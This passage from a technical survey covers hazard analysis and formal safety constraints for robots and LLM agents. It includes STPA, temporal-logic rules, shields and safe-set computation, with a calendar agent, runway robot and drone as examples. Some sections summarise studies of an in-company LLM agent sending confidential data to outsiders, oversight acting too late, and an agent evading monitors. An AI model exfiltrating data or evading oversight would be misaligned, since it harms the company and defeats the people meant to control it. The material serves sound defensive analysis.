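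Guiochet notes that STPA does not model scenarios of use and represents users as controllers, which can be unclear when a person and a robot are in physical contact. However, STPA examines causes in more depth. An analyst can use sequence diagrams to find out what people do and a control structure to find out who could have prevented the harm.

Older methods concentrate on failures. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a component, lists the ways it can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the faults, or combinations of faults, that could cause it. Both are useful for finding why the runway robot's brakes might not work, and Guiochet considers them better suited to later stages of development. They are less likely to reveal the calendar leak, in which every component works. Carlucci, Fillingham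 and colleagues add in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that a fault tree assumes an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually. They also chose not to use HAZOP, because it assumes that every step has a clear design intent to deviate from. A general-purpose agent often has no such intent written down.

### When the controller is learned or general

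The safety frameworks of leading AI companies mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards. To show what STPA could add, Mylius analysed an LLM agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. The analysis covers the company's staff, automated monitors and code review as well as the model. It follows one loss and one hazard from a longer list. The loss is the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and the hazard is the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders.

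In one of the resulting scenarios, the staff who can shut the agent down detect an attempt to send data out but act too late, because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a program issues a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug prevents the wipe and nothing reports that the memory is still there. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

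Mylius analysed a set-up from a published sketch of a safety argument, not a running system. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding causes it had missed is weak evidence that STPA outperforms other careful methods. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. The paper also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This evidence is more practical, though the link between the defects and the incidents was judged afterwards.

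Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar setting, a coding agent inside a generic AI company whose controls they reconstructed from public documents. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of their eight hazards is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the deployed model can do. Starting from this hazard, they used STPA to identify an unsafe control action in which the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The cause may be a slow approval procedure or an alert stuck in a queue.

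They also applied two related methods. They used the first to check whether published plans assign every responsibility to somebody, and found that the plans name an authority for expanding the agent's deployment but none for restricting it. They used the second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for harm that builds up through normal variation in everyday work. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Pressure to work faster can also lead a company to relax its permissions, alerts and review rules together, in small steps.

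Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that no operational data confirms any of this. They decline to rank the hazards because estimates of likelihood would look better founded than they are. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

Hazard analysis is difficult for trained policies because nobody can read separate control functions out of a neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace the control structure with the phases of a mission. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million time steps, divided its flight through a forest into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and analysed obstacle avoidance. Then they added wind and more trees to see when the unsafe control actions occurred.

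With a single tree, the drone succeeded in all flights in still air, 95 per cent of flights in wind of 4.5 metres per second, and 55 per cent in wind of 9 metres per second. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 per cent. The usual fault was steering too strongly or too weakly. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

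The evidence from Senczyszyn and colleagues does not support that conclusion. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, the first hazard on their list. They flew it 20 times in still air, and a drone that crashed in 14 per cent of flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 without a crash. The experiment is more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that none remain. They changed the training to include more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report the results, and they did not test a real drone.

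### Yield and repeatability

A team choosing a method wants to know which one finds more hazards, and whether another team would find the same ones. Guiochet gives some evidence on the first question from the robotic walker. In an initial workshop, a safety analyst and robotics experts identified six hazards. The HAZOP-UML study found all six and ten more, including that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analysing the robot's operating modes with a third type of diagram added no hazards to those found from the use cases and messages.

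This was not a controlled comparison, because a workshop and a systematic study differ in people and effort as well as method, and one robot is a small sample. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, since an analyst can lengthen it by splitting one hazard into several. For example, Guiochet separates falls that the robot causes from other falls, which is sensible because the remedies differ, but another analyst might have merged them.

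On repeatability, the numbers from four robots are suggestive.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm, first project | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Factory robot with an arm, later project | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |
| Robotic walker | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Runway robot | 1,623 | 226 (14%) | 10 |

The two factory robots did similar work, and Guiochet rates the projects as nearly equal in complexity. Yet one analyst, an engineer, interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations, while the other, a doctoral student, interpreted 6 per cent. The student still listed more hazards. Some of the difference may come from the robots, but it suggests that analysts vary a lot in what they consider worth writing up. The number of interpreted deviations is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness. Each study took one person less than half a month,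 so it would be practical to have a second analyst repeat one.

A proper test would have several analysts study the same system separately and then compare their lists of hazards. Neither Guiochet nor Carlucci and colleagues did this. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a written record, but a team still can't tell from it how much a second analysis would add.

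### Analysis with the help of language models

STPA is tedious enough that engineers have begun to use LLMs for parts of it. Carlucci and colleagues had one LLM suggest loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and another sort them into groups. They then reviewed the output themselves. They warn that using LLMs this way can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

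*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that automates more of the work. An LLM writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty entry for each of the four ways every control action can be unsafe, and the LLM must fill in each entry or justify leaving it out. This prevents the LLM from skipping, for example, the case where an action comes too late. But the software creates entries only for controllers the LLM has listed. If the LLM omits the outside assistant that receives forwarded mail, the software creates no entries for what that assistant might do.

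Such a tool can invent a safety standard, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which model produced an entry. The developers therefore applied STPA to the tool itself. The resulting safeguards include logging every LLM call and blocking the export of a report as a PDF or email until the software's automatic checks find no errors. An engineer can override the block but must write down a reason.

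In one experiment, two strong models ran the tool on its own design. Their output covered 18 of the 21 principles for writing an analysis and all eight for the machinery around it. A weaker pair covered only 12 of the writing principles and three of the other eight, so the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the model. On 20 adversarial test cases, the 21 writing principles raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

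The LLM mentioned the most hazards of AI tools when the developers gave it no rules, though they had expected stronger rules to make it mention more. An earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. They measured coverage by searching for particular wording, which cannot show whether a hazard is real or whether the analysis missed an important one.

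The tool also shows how hard it is to measure agreement between analyses. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, though the range reflects differences between the systems as well as between the models. An early version compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. Comparing shared words helped, but it still found matches 43 to 61 percentage points less often than comparing by meaning. Anyone comparing human analysts' lists would face the same problem.

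### Signs of a poor analysis

A reviewer can often recognise a weak analysis without knowing the system well. One sign is that the listed hazards are really component failures. If the calendar agent's list includes "the email filter crashes", the team will protect the filter and may overlook a leak that occurs while the filter is running. Good analysts make this mistake too. Masson's ten hazards include insufficient battery charge, which Leveson and Thomas would call a cause of the robot being stranded on the runway. Guiochet admits that choosing the right level of description takes considerable expertise, because the deviation, its effect on the task and its effect in the real world could each be mistaken for the hazard.

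An unsafe control action listed without its context is another warning sign. "The agent sends an email" describes most of the agent's proper work, so a constraint derived from it would either forbid all email or be meaningless. The entry has to include what the email contains and who receives it, because those details become the conditions of the formal constraint.

Counting the entries of each type can also reveal omissions. A list that contains only things the agent must not do has probably missed the actions it must take, and take in time. A monitor built from such a list would stop the calendar agent from leaking private details but would never make it tell Bob that his meeting had moved.

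Sometimes an entry is in the wrong category, which can lead to the wrong requirement. Mylius lists the ineffective memory wipe as a control action that was not provided, although the program did give the command. Requiring the command would therefore change nothing. The useful requirement is to check afterwards that the memory is empty.

Finally, a reviewer should ask whether the analysts left out dangers because a safeguard already existed. Mylius's third stage deliberately ignores safeguards. If the calendar team omits the leak because a filter would catch it, readers of the analysis won't know that safety depends on the filter, and a later team may remove it to make the agent faster.

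## Writing a hazard as a formal constraint

A hazard analysis describes hazards in ordinary sentences, such as "the agent sends an email containing information that the recipient is not allowed to see". A program can enforce a rule against this hazard only after someone has defined which situations the rule covers, what counts as the action, and when the rule applies. Translating the sentence into a formula can change its meaning, so a precise formula may still forbid something other than what the analysts intended.

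### From a sentence to a formula

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave STPA's unsafe control actions a formal structure. Each one has four parts and a link to a hazard. Take the sentence "the train door controller provides the open-door command while the train is moving":

- The controller is the train door controller.
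- The type is "provided" (the alternative is "not provided").
- The action is the open-door command.
- The context is that the train is moving.
- The linked hazard is that the doors are open while the train moves.

The context needs the most care. Thomas builds it from conditions such as "train motion is moving", each of which gives one variable one value. The variables come from the list of hazards. A continuous variable such as speed needs only a few values, because for the doors it matters only whether the speed is zero.

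Now write $c$ for "the context holds" and $a$ for "the controller takes the action". The rule against the unsafe control action is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(c \rightarrow \neg a),$$

which reads "always, if the context holds, the action is not taken". The operator $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. In a constraint model, this formula removes the action from the permitted set $K(s)$ for every state $s$ in which the context holds.

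Because the parts are separate, software can list every combination of controller, type, action and context, and engineers can remove the harmless ones. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts, but 20 give more than a million. In a doctoral dissertation with the same title, Thomas (2013) therefore recommends broad variables. "Emergency", for example, covers anything that requires an evacuation, so fire, smoke and toxic gas do not need separate columns. The list is complete only for the hazards the team started with. Thomas treats doors that stay shut at a routine stop as harmless, for example, because inconvenience to passengers is not on the hazard list.

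Thomas also derives what the controller has to do. Let $H_P(c)$ be true if giving the command in context $c$ causes a hazard, let $H_N(c)$ be true if withholding it does, and let $D(c)$ be true if the controller gives the command. Safety requires

$$H_P(c) \Rightarrow \neg D(c) \quad\text{and}\quad H_N(c) \Rightarrow D(c).$$

If both $H_P$ and $H_N$ are true in some context, no controller can meet these conditions. For example, if a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors may injure passengers and keeping them shut may trap them. Software can find such conflicts, but engineers have to resolve them. Thomas resolves this one by assuming that passengers can escape into the next carriage, so the doors can stay shut. He allows engineers to accept the lesser hazard in some cases, but prefers a design change that avoids both.

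### Actions that come late, early or not at all

Thomas's formal structure has only two types and handles timing separately. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) gives a formula for each of six types, using three more operators. $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next step", $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", and $a\,\mathbf{R}\,c$ ("$a$ releases $c$") means that $c$ must stay true up to and including the step in which $a$ happens.

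| Type | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | $\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow \neg a)$ | The controller never acts in this context |
| Not provided | $\mathbf{G}((\neg c \wedge \mathbf{X}c) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(a\,\mathbf{R}\,c \wedge \mathbf{F}a))$ | Once the context begins, the controller acts at least once before it ends |
| Too late | $\mathbf{G}(\neg c \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(c \rightarrow a))$ | The controller acts in the step in which the context begins |
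| Too early | $\mathbf{G}((\neg c \wedge \mathbf{X}c) \rightarrow \neg a)$ | The controller does not act in the last step before the context begins |
| Applied too long | $\mathbf{G}((c \wedge a) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg c \rightarrow \neg a))$ | An action under way stops when the context ends |
| Stopped too soon | $\mathbf{G}((c \wedge a) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg a \rightarrow \neg c))$ | An action under way continues while the context lasts |

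For "not provided" and "too late", they add a clause for runs in which the context already holds at the start.

"Not provided" is ambiguous in English. An earlier translation by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used $\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow a)$, which requires the action at every step where the context holds. If the context is "the meeting has moved", the calendar agent would have to email Bob over and over. Under Petzold and von Hanxleden's reading, one email is enough, but it may come at any time, even after the meeting. A monitor could never report a violation, because an agent that has not yet sent the email might still send it. An obligation that a monitor must enforce therefore needs a deadline or a fixed place in a sequence.

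Petzold and von Hanxleden also found that the earlier formula for "too late" rejects a run in which the context and the action are both present from the first step, even though the action is on time. A simple way to catch such mistakes is to write a few short runs, some good and some bad, and check that the formula accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones.

Petzold and von Hanxleden's formula for "too early" fails this test in one case. Suppose the agent announces a new meeting time in step 1, does nothing in step 2, and the calendar accepts the change in step 3. The formula forbids an announcement only in step 2, so it allows this run. The formula also depends on what will be true in the next step, which a monitor may be unable to determine in time. A better rule would forbid the announcement from when the agent requests the change until the calendar accepts it. They generate a state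 machine for the controller from their formulas, and prove that it satisfies all of them except those for "too early".

### Five forms of constraint

Some hazards do not fit the pattern of an action in a context. The table below gives a formula and an example for each main form.

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State invariant | $\mathbf{G}\,(v < v_{\max})$ | The runway robot's speed $v$ stays below its maximum |
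| Context-dependent prohibition | $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{moving} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{open})$ | The train doors do not open while the train moves |
| Obligation or ordering rule | $\mathbf{G}\,(u \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg o\;\mathbf{U}\;m_i))$ for every attendee $i$ | After an update $u$, the calendar agent emails each attendee ($m_i$) before it makes any other kind of tool call ($o$) |
| Information-flow rule | $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{send}(x,r) \rightarrow r \in \text{readers}(x))$ | An email $x$ goes to a recipient $r$ only if $r$ may see everything that went into it |
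| Bound on probability or expected cost | $\Pr(\mathbf{F}\,h) \le p$ or $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t k_t\right] \le d$ | A drone hits a building ($h$) in at most one flight in 1,000; the calendar agent's leaks ($k_t$ in step $t$) average at most one in ten years |

($\mathbf{U}$ means "until".)

A state invariant is enough when the danger can be identified from the state alone, whatever action led there. Masson writes the runway robot's speed limit as a state invariant. A prohibition suits an action that is dangerous in some states but harmless in others, such as opening a train's doors, which is harmless at a platform.

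An ordering rule depends on what has already happened, so it yields permitted actions for each state only if the state records that history.

Information-flow rules concern where data came from, which the finished text may not reveal. "I'm busy at noon" in an email might come from a private appointment or a public holiday. A strict test would check whether the agent would have written the same email if the private appointment had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. Engineers therefore label the data and apply the same label to anything derived from it. A program can check labels at each step, but it will block some emails that reveal nothing private.

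Bounds on probability and cost are the hardest to monitor. Schirmer (2025) explains in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification proves a property for every run of a model, whereas a monitor checks the run in progress. One run cannot show that collisions happen in fewer than one flight in 1,000, so checking that bound requires either a probabilistic model or records of many flights.

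The choice between limiting the probability of a leak and limiting the expected number of leaked details also matters. Suppose a company requires that the chance of any leak on a given day be at most 1 in 3,650. An agent that leaks 500 private details on one day in ten years, and none on any other day, meets this requirement. It does not meet a limit of one expected leaked detail in ten years, because it leaks an average of 500 in that time.

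### The calendar agent's two rules

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the calendar agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. In their scenario, the agent asks the user whether to move a noon meeting with Bob to 3 p.m. The user agrees, and the agent then reveals the conflicting medical appointment in its email.

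The agent must therefore keep private information, such as personal reasons for the change, out of notification emails unless the user has authorised sharing it, and it must promptly notify all the other attendees of every update.

Doshi and colleagues turn the first requirement into an information-flow rule, which keeps event details out of emails to non-attendees and protects derived information at least as strictly. They turn the second into an ordering rule, which requires one email to every attendee directly after each call to the update tool.

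Both specifications differ slightly from the requirements. The first requirement covers personal reasons from any source, but the information-flow rule labels only event details. If the user types "move it, I have a hospital appointment" into the chat, that sentence has no label unless the user adds one. The second requirement applies when the agent updates an event, but the ordering rule applies whenever the agent calls the update tool, even if the call fails. After a failed call, the agent would have to announce a change that never happened.

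A more serious problem is that the two rules can conflict. The tool that lists events gives the LLM the details of all of them. Only the user may read about the treatment, but Bob may also read about the meeting. If text derived from both events inherits both labels, only the user may read it. The information-flow rule then forbids any email the LLM writes to Bob, even one that gives only the new time, but the ordering rule requires an email to him.

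The most conservative policy Doshi and colleagues mention blocks every email after the agent has listed events, and it runs into this contradiction. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the LLM before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could instead allow emails that follow an approved template or pass a keyword filter. Of these options, hiding the events addresses the cause, because the LLM can't repeat details it doesn't have.

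Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four lists:

| List | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies a flow automatically | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | One email to each attendee after every update |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

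The allowlist matters for safety as well as convenience. People who have to approve every tool call soon do so out of habit, so the agent should ask only when the answer is uncertain and could prevent a loss.

The rules also depend on labels that tools seldom supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLMs to tools, makes these labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring at least three, covering what the tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool could also mark data as "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user. Labels can still be wrong through dishonesty or carelessness, so Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or have the labels certified.

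The idea was tested on a model of the tools, messages and labels written in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. The model defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool, and Alloy searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that put private data in an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found no violation. It also found sequences in which the agent still did its job, creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without a leak.

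This result is useful because it covers anything an LLM might try within the modelled steps, whether by mistake or under an attacker's influence. But it doesn't cover sequences longer than the bound, and it holds only if the labels are correct and the model matches the real tools. No engine yet existed to enforce the rules on a working agent.

### The robot that must not move without communication

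Some hazards cannot be written directly as formulas, because the monitor cannot observe them or cannot prevent them. One such hazard for the runway robot is that nobody can clear the runway when an aircraft has to make an emergency landing.

Masson, who had ruled out having the robot drive itself off, replaced the hazard in two steps. If the operator knows where the robot is, the operator can fetch it, so the rule became "the location of the robot must be known at any time". A monitor cannot observe what an operator knows, but the robot regularly transmits its position. Masson assumes that the position and the radio link are reliable enough for every transmitted position to be correct. The operator can then lose track of the robot only if it moves while the link is down. The final rule is

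$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{link} \rightarrow v = 0).$$

The monitor observes how long the link has been down and whether the robot is moving, and stops the robot as soon as the link fails. Masson notes that no established method exists for this kind of reformulation, so it depends on the analyst's expertise.

A substitute is sound if the rule and its assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together exclude the hazard:

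$$\text{rule} \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{hazard}.$$

Writing down the assumptions shows what the rule doesn't cover. The reported position must be correct, and the operator must be available and have enough time to reach the robot. Masson leaves availability to an operating rule and assumes there is enough time. But an operator walking the length of a 3-kilometre runway at 1.5 metres per second would take 33 minutes to reach a robot at the other end, and an aircraft in trouble may not be able to wait that long. The robot could comply with the rule, with its position shown correctly on the operator's tablet, and still be on the runway when the aircraft lands.

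The rule can contribute to the original hazard. When the link fails, the monitor stops the robot on the runway, whereas without the monitor it might have finished its work and left. LAAS-CNRS, where Masson developed the monitor, gives a milder version of the rule in *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela*. In this version, the robot must not travel a long distance without communication. This tolerates short interruptions, but somebody has to decide what distance counts as long, and the operator may have to search for the robot within that distance.

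### Rules with exceptions

Rules that come from law, ethics or good manners usually have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a language for such rules in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). They call them SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five adjectives in the title. They worked out the language's syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred it to nested "if" statements because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

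The main example is a firefighting drone that films a warehouse. One rule reads "when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome". If the camera starts near a person, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds to warn that it is recording. If it can't, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken, it has to fly back to base. The language can therefore set a deadline, which "eventually" in LTL does not, and specify what the agent should do if it misses it. Prohibitions also need a time limit, so that they don't disable an action permanently. For example, the drone must not fly home for five minutes after sounding the alarm, because it might bring the noise close to its operators.

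Exceptions use the word "unless". Another rule tells the drone to sound its alarm whenever the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. It covers three cases:

| Situation when the camera starts | Required response |
|---|---|
| 35 °C or below, nobody nearby | Sound the alarm |
| 35 °C or below, person nearby | Go home |
| Above 35 °C | None |

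Getir Yaman and colleagues treat the high temperature as a sign of fire, which they consider more important than a bystander's privacy. In a plain LTL formula, the writer would have to add the negation of every exception to the context by hand, and could easily forget one.

Their software translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for processes that run in discrete time, and checks them for conflict and redundancy. Two rules conflict if the agent can't obey both. For example, if one rule requires the alarm within two seconds when a person is nearby, and another forbids it then for five minutes, the drone has to break one of them. A rule is redundant if the others already guarantee it. For example, a rule that requires the alarm with no deadline is redundant if another requires it within two seconds in the same circumstances. Redundancy isn't dangerous in itself, but an engineer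 who later relaxes the two-second rule may not realise that the other rule still applies.

After the experts resolve the problems, the software can check whether a model of the agent obeys the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the whole process to the drone and to a robot that helps people get dressed.

A conflict check compares only what the experts wrote, not what they intended. The rule that sends the drone home is meant to prevent a loud alarm near a person, but it doesn't forbid the alarm, and the earlier rule requires the alarm in the same situation. The drone can obey both rules by turning for home and sounding the alarm within two seconds, which defeats the purpose of the second rule. The experts would have to add an explicit prohibition on the alarm before the software could find the conflict.

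### Errors to look for

Many faulty constraints use a variable that nobody can observe. Thomas points out that designers cannot make a controller safe if it has no access to the values that the hazards depend on. The runway robot, for instance, has to pass its light sensor close over the lamps but keep it away from people. Its two original laser sensors could detect an obstacle but could not distinguish a lamp from a person. The only safe rule would have kept the light sensor away from both, so the robot could not have measured anything. Masson solved this by adding a third laser sensor to the arm that carries the light sensor.

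Even when a variable has a sensor, the formula applies only to what the sensor reports. The drone's "personNearby" variable comes from its cameras and vision software. If the software fails to detect a bystander, the drone can film that person without a warning and still comply with the rule.

Another common error is to write a rule that never applies. The formula $\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow \neg a)$ is true of any run in which $c$ never occurs. If the calendar tool never marks anything as private, the rule against private data in emails holds even when the agent leaks the medical appointment. The checking software reports no violations whether the rule is working or never applies. The team should also use the software to find a run in which the rule blocks something, and should treat data without a label as private.

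A check that considers one action at a time can miss contradictions. Thomas's check compares giving a command with withholding the same command, so it misses cases where two commands are required at the same moment but only one can be given. The calendar agent's ordering rule, taken literally, creates such a case. If the email to each attendee must come directly after an update, and the agent makes one tool call at a time, it cannot comply when there are two attendees. The formula in the table of five forms avoids the problem by letting the notifications follow one another. Petzold and von Hanxleden's method for generating a controller requires engineers to remove all contradictions first.

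Thresholds often have no recorded source. The drone's 35 °C limit is meant to indicate a fire, but the air in southern Spain is often hotter than that in summer. On such a day the drone could film bystanders without restriction when nothing was burning. A team should record the measurement, law or decision about tolerable risk that each number comes from, so that a later team knows what to check before changing it. For example, the calendar agent's limit on leaks per task assumes 1,000 tasks a day, so the team has to halve it if the workload doubles.

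## Computing which states and actions are permitted

As the drone in cell 4A showed, a constraint model has to exclude both the hazardous states and the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. If the model has a finite number of states, a short algorithm can find all the states to exclude.

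### Removing states until nothing changes

Write $H$ for the hazardous states and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ for all the states that may follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. There can be several, because the environment also acts, and $\text{Post}$ includes every outcome that the model allows, however unlikely. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with the non-hazardous states, $W_0 = S \setminus H$.
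2. Remove every state in which no action keeps all possible successors inside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is the safe set.

In symbols, each round computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The constraint model then permits an action in a state of $W$ if all its possible successors lie in $W$:

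$$K(s) = \{\, a : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

The loop must end, because every round except the last removes at least one of a finite number of states. Each state left in $W$ has at least one permitted action, so the agent never gets stuck. The loop also removes only states from which the agent cannot guarantee avoiding a hazard. For example, if it removes a state in round 3, then whatever the agent does there, the environment can move it to a hazardous state or to one removed in an earlier round, and so reach a hazard in at most three steps.

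Researchers call this procedure solving a safety game, with the agent and the environment as the two players. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Private data and an open channel

For example, an office agent might be able to read a private file and open a channel to an outside service. An automatic sync that the agent cannot stop may at any moment send whatever the agent holds through an open channel. The hazard is a leak of the file's data. Before any leak, there are four states, since the agent either holds the data or doesn't, and the channel is either open or closed.

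In the first round, the algorithm removes the state in which the agent holds the data and the channel is open. Nothing has leaked yet in this state, but the sync may run before the agent can close the channel or discard the data, so every action could lead directly to a leak. In each of the other three states, the agent can wait without changing the state, so the second round removes no states and the algorithm stops.

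| State | Permitted actions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| No data, channel closed | Read, open, wait | None |
| Data held, channel closed | Discard, wait | Open |
| No data, channel open | Close, wait | Read |
| Data held, channel open | Removed from the safe set | |

Reading and opening are dangerous only in combination, and the agent may do either one first. A team that assessed each action separately would have to ban one of them completely or miss the danger.

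Now suppose that another program on the same computer can also open the channel. The first round goes as before. In the second, the algorithm removes the state in which the agent holds the data and the channel is closed, because the other program can open the channel whatever the agent does. The third round removes nothing, and the agent may no longer read the private file at all. The engineers can restore that ability by stopping the other program from opening the channel. If they had left the other program out of the model, the algorithm would have wrongly returned the first table.

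### Shields for agents that learn

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe set before an agent's training begins and build a shield from it. In their main example, an agent operates the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and must learn to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. When open, the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank.

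Each state consists of the water level and how long the valve has had its current setting, which gives a game with 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the specification requires it to stay below 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can lower the level by 3 litres. Both limits follow from the specification and the flow rates, so engineers don't have to choose a margin.

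A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent lets permitted actions through and replaces the others, which works even with an agent that has finished training. But an agent trained with a shield after it may never learn to avoid a forbidden action, since the replacement can earn a good reward. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training.

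The shield needs only an abstraction of the world, a simplified model that includes everything the real environment may do that affects safety. The tank's abstraction leaves out the heater, for instance, and the agent learns about it from experience. Other actors are part of the environment, so the shield treats them as opponents who may make any move the abstraction allows. It assumes that people drawing water from the tank may take nothing or a full litre in any second, whichever is worse.

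### Stopping distance

Distance and speed vary continuously, so no program can go through their values one by one. For a vehicle moving in a straight line, a formula gives the safe set directly. If the monitor needs a time $t$ to react and the brakes then slow the vehicle at a rate $b$, a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ needs the distance

$$D(v) = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance to the prohibited zone in which the distance is at least $D(v)$. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared for the runway robot, whose top speed is 1.4 metres per second.

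| Speed (m/s) | Distance while reacting (m) | Distance while braking (m) | Total (m) | Needlessly forbidden by a fixed 1.40 m margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0.945 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 1.265 |

A monitor that does not observe speed has to use the margin for top speed everywhere. At 0.3 metres per second, 90 per cent of that margin is unnecessary. Along 100 metres of boundary, the unnecessary part covers about 126 square metres where the robot could work slowly without any danger of entering the zone, and the robot cannot measure any lamp there. A monitor that also observes speed can let the robot come closer as it slows down. Half a metre from the zone, for example, the robot may travel at up to 0.74 metres per second.

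However, the fixed margin is simpler to build and check. Masson uses one for the robot's prohibited zones, and the robot stops completely as soon as the distance falls below a threshold.

### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) from LAAS-CNRS, which Machin, Guiochet and colleagues presented in *SMOF* (2018), uses margins to derive a monitor's rules. It divides the states into three classes. A catastrophic state violates an invariant, and the model treats it as irreversible. A warning state is one step away from a catastrophic state. All other states are safe. Masson illustrates the classes with the robot's speed limit, $v < v_{\max}$:

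| Class | Speed | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Below $v_{\max} - \text{margin}$ | Nothing |
| Warning | From $v_{\max} - \text{margin}$ up to $v_{\max}$ | Brakes |
| Catastrophic | $v_{\max}$ or more | Too late to prevent the violation |

The model assumes that the speed cannot jump from the safe class to the catastrophic class between two observations. The warning class between them has to be wide enough to make this true. Assuming the robot can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the speed and act, the robot can gain 0.15 metres per second in that time. If the limit is 1.4 metres per second, the warning class must therefore start at 1.25 metres per second or lower.

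Braking also works reliably only if the robot was in the safe class at the previous observation. If the robot has been in the warning class for longer, its speed may already be just below the limit, and it may exceed the limit before the brakes take effect. SMOF's software searches for combinations of interventions that cut every path from a warning state to a catastrophic one. For the speed limit, it finds exactly one strategy, braking whenever the speed is in the warning class.

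"Safe" has a narrower meaning in SMOF than in "safe set". A robot that has just entered the warning class is still in the safe set because it can still brake in time, but it may leave the safe set if it stays in the warning class without braking.

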